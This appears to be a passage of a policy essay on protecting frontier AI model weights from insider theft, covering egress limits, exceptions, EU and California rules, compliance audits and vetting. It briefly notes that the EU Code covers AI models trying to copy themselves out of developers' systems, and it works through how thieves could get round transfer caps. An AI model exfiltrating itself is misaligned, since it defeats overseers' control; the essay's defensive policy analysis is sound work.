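Google took 19 months to learn of Ding's copying. In that time, a thief limited to 1 gigabyte an hour could have removed a 2-terabyte file almost seven times. The cap also has to apply to the whole network, because if each account had its own cap, a thief with ten accounts could take the file in about eight days.

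A cap is hardest to apply to the service that answers customers. If the service produces a trillion tokens a day, at about four bytes each, it sends out 4 terabytes of text daily, twice the size of the file. A single low cap would shut it down. But if the work is spread evenly over 1,000 servers, each needs to send only 4 gigabytes a day. At that rate, a thief would need 500 days to send out the whole file using one server, but only half a day using all of them.

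An egress limit requires less cooperation than a rule against moving weights, because it slows the transfer even if a researcher near a deadline objects. People still set the limit, however. According to the essay *Closing the AI Security Gap*, Anthropic enforces its limit in the network, while RAND's SL4 calls for a limit in hardware. An administrator could presumably raise a network limit from a desk, but changing a hardware limit may require going to the machine, where a colleague or a camera could see it happen.

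Exceptions make compliance matter again. Developers have to move whole models to new data centres and to the cloud companies that run them, and they cannot wait 83 days each time. Suppose an engineer gets permission to send one model at 1 terabyte an hour, which takes two hours. If the exception stays open for the rest of the day, another 11 copies could follow.

The developer now depends on the engineer to give the true destination, the approver to read the request, and somebody to close the exception. The flight from Minot was also a legitimate transfer, and the warheads left because people did not check what they were sending.

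Software can do part of this work by closing the exception once 2 terabytes have gone to the named address. It can also catch a mix-up like Minot's by comparing the file's digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from its contents, with the one on the request. The approver would still have to judge whether the recipient needed the model at all.

### The authority behind the rules

A company needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to run a nuclear power plant in the United States. Mitch and colleagues describe how the commission uses its licensing power. Licensees have to report events that could compromise security, and inspectors concentrate on licensees with recurring or serious problems. The commission can change, suspend or revoke a licence, and it publishes its enforcement actions. At the nuclear weapons sites, which the government owns, the Department of Energy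 can replace the contractor and decide who may work near nuclear material.

No AI developer needs a comparable licence to hold frontier weights. The European Union comes closest to setting outside requirements for how developers protect them. According to the Georgetown research centre CSET, the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. Companies that do not sign the Code must still show that they comply with the Act.

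The Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) says signatories will often need to use at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. It requires signatories to protect model weights against theft until they publish or securely delete them, but exempts any model less capable than one already free to download. An appendix covers insider threats, including AI models that try to copy themselves out of the developer's systems.

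California's SB 53, signed on 29 September 2025, leaves more to the company than nuclear custody rules do. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer by "internal or external parties", according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). New York's RAISE Act is nearly identical. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither law sets a minimum standard for the framework.

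The company therefore writes the rule it has to obey. This gives it a reason to promise little about insiders, because a precise promise is easier to break than a vague one. The earlier dispute over Anthropic's security standard arose because the standard was specific enough for a critic to test.

California's penalties are also modest for companies of this size. The state's Attorney General enforces penalties of up to $1 million, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50 (2025). The fine alone would not justify a control costing $20 million a year, but a company may still comply to protect its reputation or its investment in the model.

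Under SB 53, a developer might also not have to report the theft that matters most here, in which someone has copied the weights but not yet used them to hurt anyone. According to a California Assembly analysis, the bill's definition of a critical safety incident covers the removal of weights only when it leads to certain results.

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* allows developers to redact details that would endanger their security, but they must describe and justify the redaction and keep the full text for five years. This is a sensible compromise, but it means the public cannot judge most insider controls from the published framework.

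A company's internal policy can be stricter than any of these laws, and the company can dismiss people who break it. But the company can also rewrite the policy or grant itself an exception. Nuclear contractors answer to an outside authority when they change or waive their rules, although Y-12 shows that such an authority can overlook problems for years.

### Compliance regimes in other industries

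Mitch and colleagues studied how American security rules work in sectors such as nuclear power, chemicals, health care and defence. They also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity between January and March 2025. They say successful regimes need an organisation with enough authority and staff, clear requirements, checks on whether companies meet them, and consequences for those that do not.

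The most useful evidence concerns organisations that assessed their own compliance. In the early years of HIPAA, the American law on health records, the government mostly relied on such self-assessments. When it began auditing a sample of organisations on its own initiative, it found widespread non-compliance, and many lacked basic safeguards. The Pentagon also let contractors attest at first that they followed its cybersecurity rules. Audits in 2019 found contractors without multifactor login or proper protection for sensitive information, and many contractors now need an independent assessment to win contracts.

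Many of these organisations had fewer resources than a frontier AI developer, so the same rate of failure at a developer would be surprising. But in February 2026 Anthropic misreported its biological weapon filters in good faith, which suggests that money and skilled staff do not make self-assessment reliable.

Outside checks have failed too. Some scanning tools that assessors used to certify the security of card payments missed known weaknesses, so companies with serious flaws received certificates. The number of HIPAA investigators, who oversee more than a million organisations, fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023 and was as low as 60 at one point, while complaints and breaches rose. Frontier AI developers would be far easier to inspect because there are so few of them, and an inspector could get to know each one.

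One of the cases resembles a workaround by government agencies. A federal programme that certifies cloud services could not keep up with demand, and some agencies used uncertified services while they waited. The interviewees in the shadow security study borrowed logins for much the same reason. If a regulator had to approve every new research tool at an AI developer, long queues would probably lead some staff to use unapproved tools.

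In the chemical industry, 18 standards described what a plant had to achieve, such as deterring theft, and left the method to the plant. This approach could suit model weights. A rule capping transfers at 1 gigabyte an hour becomes weaker once thieves can shrink the file, but it would still make sense to require that no insider be able to remove a usable model before the company detects it. An inspector would have to judge whether the company's plan achieves this.

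Mitch and colleagues did not find out which kind of regime gives the best security, because too few companies publish data on it. They also spoke to relatively few current employees of AI developers. Their study is therefore better evidence about how regimes fail than about how AI researchers would respond to one.

### Proposals for outside checks

Mitch and colleagues sketch, as one option, a mandatory regime for the developers of the highest-risk models. Government staff would inspect sites, compare plans with practice and interview employees, who could also report violations confidentially. Every quarter, companies would report how long they took to detect and respond to incidents, which is information needed to set an egress limit. Fines for the worst violations would start at $10 million and could rise by $5 million a day, and the regulator could halt training.

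The same study suggests milder arrangements, including certification as a condition of federal contracts and an industry body that certifies its own members. Developers could decline to take part in these, and an industry body might set easy standards to keep its members.

Government testers could also attack a developer's systems with its consent. The US cybersecurity agency CISA once spent eight months testing a federal agency, while commercial tests typically last two or three months. A longer test could show whether staff notice a thief who works slowly. However, government test teams are short-staffed, and developers may not want officials inside their networks.

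Amendments to California's SB 1047 would have required third-party audits from 2028, according to the California Assembly. The governor vetoed that bill. SB 53, which the state later passed, requires a developer only to describe how it uses outside assessors, not to hire one.

A 2026 proposal by Delaney and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, would have developers give regulators a confidential annex on their defences against insiders. The annex would list roughly how many employees and contractors have each kind of access, including access to the weights themselves. It would also describe vetting, logging, rate limits, multi-person approval, and the channels staff can use if someone tries to coerce them.

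The item most relevant to compliance is a record of employees and contractors who disregarded security rules, "whether or not malicious intent was established". The record would include workarounds, which court cases almost never reveal. Delaney and colleagues want a new report every three months, and another within 14 days if something invalidates the company's argument that a model is safe to use internally. Companies would have to explain anything they left out and present the strongest arguments against their own conclusions. Engineers in the nuclear and aviation industries assess their own designs in a similar way.

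The proposal recommends confidentiality because a description of the controls could guide a thief. The company would still write the annex, however, and the proposal acknowledges that its usefulness depends on how well the regulator can assess it. Companies that do not look for violations would also report fewer of them, so regulators could ask for results that are harder to distort, such as the share of bad requests planted as tests that approvers refused. The proposal does not list that figure.

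### The dispute over nuclear-style rules

Supporters of stricter rules argue that a developer bears only part of the harm from a theft, which is also why governments regulate nuclear and chemical sites. Mitch and colleagues think strict government standards may be justified if frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, and that lighter arrangements are more suitable if it could not.

People disagree about that condition. Mitch and colleagues note that there is little precedent for a private AI company's security lapse causing serious harm to society, unlike in nuclear energy or electric power. They also quote Meta's chief AI scientist at the time calling fears of such threats "preposterously ridiculous". In 2024, RAND knew of one leak, or arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its day, citing press reports about Meta and Mistral. Those leaks did not lead to a catastrophe,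 but they are weak evidence about what a thief could do now, because today's models are far more capable.

Critics' most immediate worry is that strict rules could slow American developers while competitors in China work without them. The rules could also shut out small companies that cannot afford a security department. Supporters can reply that a common rule reduces the pressure to relax security, because no domestic competitor gains by ignoring it. A developer that saves a month by relaxing its security, and then loses its weights, also gives away much of what it gained in that month. This reply is strongest for controls that take little time, such as a cap on outgoing data, and weaker for a rule that two people must attend every experiment.

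Nuclear-style vetting could also make it harder for developers to hire and keep researchers. Requiring a US security clearance would exclude non-citizens, and AI companies rely heavily on researchers from abroad. Mitch and colleagues suggest a more limited background check that could include foreign nationals, but the government would need new legal powers to carry it out. Some researchers might also quit over random drug tests and yearly interviews with a psychologist, and some can afford to. *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites reports that 600 current and former OpenAI staff sold shares for a total of $6.6 billion in October 2025, an average of $11 million each.

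Checking for foreign ties also raises concerns about discrimination, because the check will mostly flag people who have such ties. It has the same base-rate problem as alerts. If one of 1,000 employees works for a foreign state, a check that flags 80% of agents and 2% of everyone else will flag about 20 innocent people. Databases can also be out of date. To reduce bias, California bars employers from asking about criminal history on a first job application.

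The American chemical programme identified at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism who sought access to chemical plants, though some of them may have been harmless. A developer could limit the damage from mistaken suspicions by using a doubtful vetting result only to restrict access to raw weights, and by letting the employee challenge it. Vetting would still do little to prevent workarounds, because most of them come from people whose backgrounds contain nothing of concern.

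Even people who favour regulation worry about compliance that exists only on paper. A security expert told Mitch and colleagues that organisations under rigid rules may treat compliance as a "check-the-box" exercise and assume that finishing it makes them secure. Some Y-12 guards signed for training they had not received. But a security manager who worked under the detailed American rules for classified information said their clarity made them easier to follow. With software, an inspector can replace some of the paperwork with direct tests. To check the egress limit, for example, the inspector can ask the company to send out a dummy file and watch what happens, instead of reading a signed statement that the limit works.

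*Closing the AI Security Gap*, whose author also worked on the reporting proposal, takes a position between the two sides. It calls for stronger security, close to SL4 or higher, starting with internal models that are riskier than anything the company has released. But it warns that plans that ignore the burden on staff will lead to inertia, and it recommends that companies survey employees about how stricter controls would affect their work. Limiting the strictest rules to a few models would also mean that fewer researchers have to follow them. Researchers might then have a reason to work on a less protected model instead, which would be an improvement if they never needed the dangerous one.
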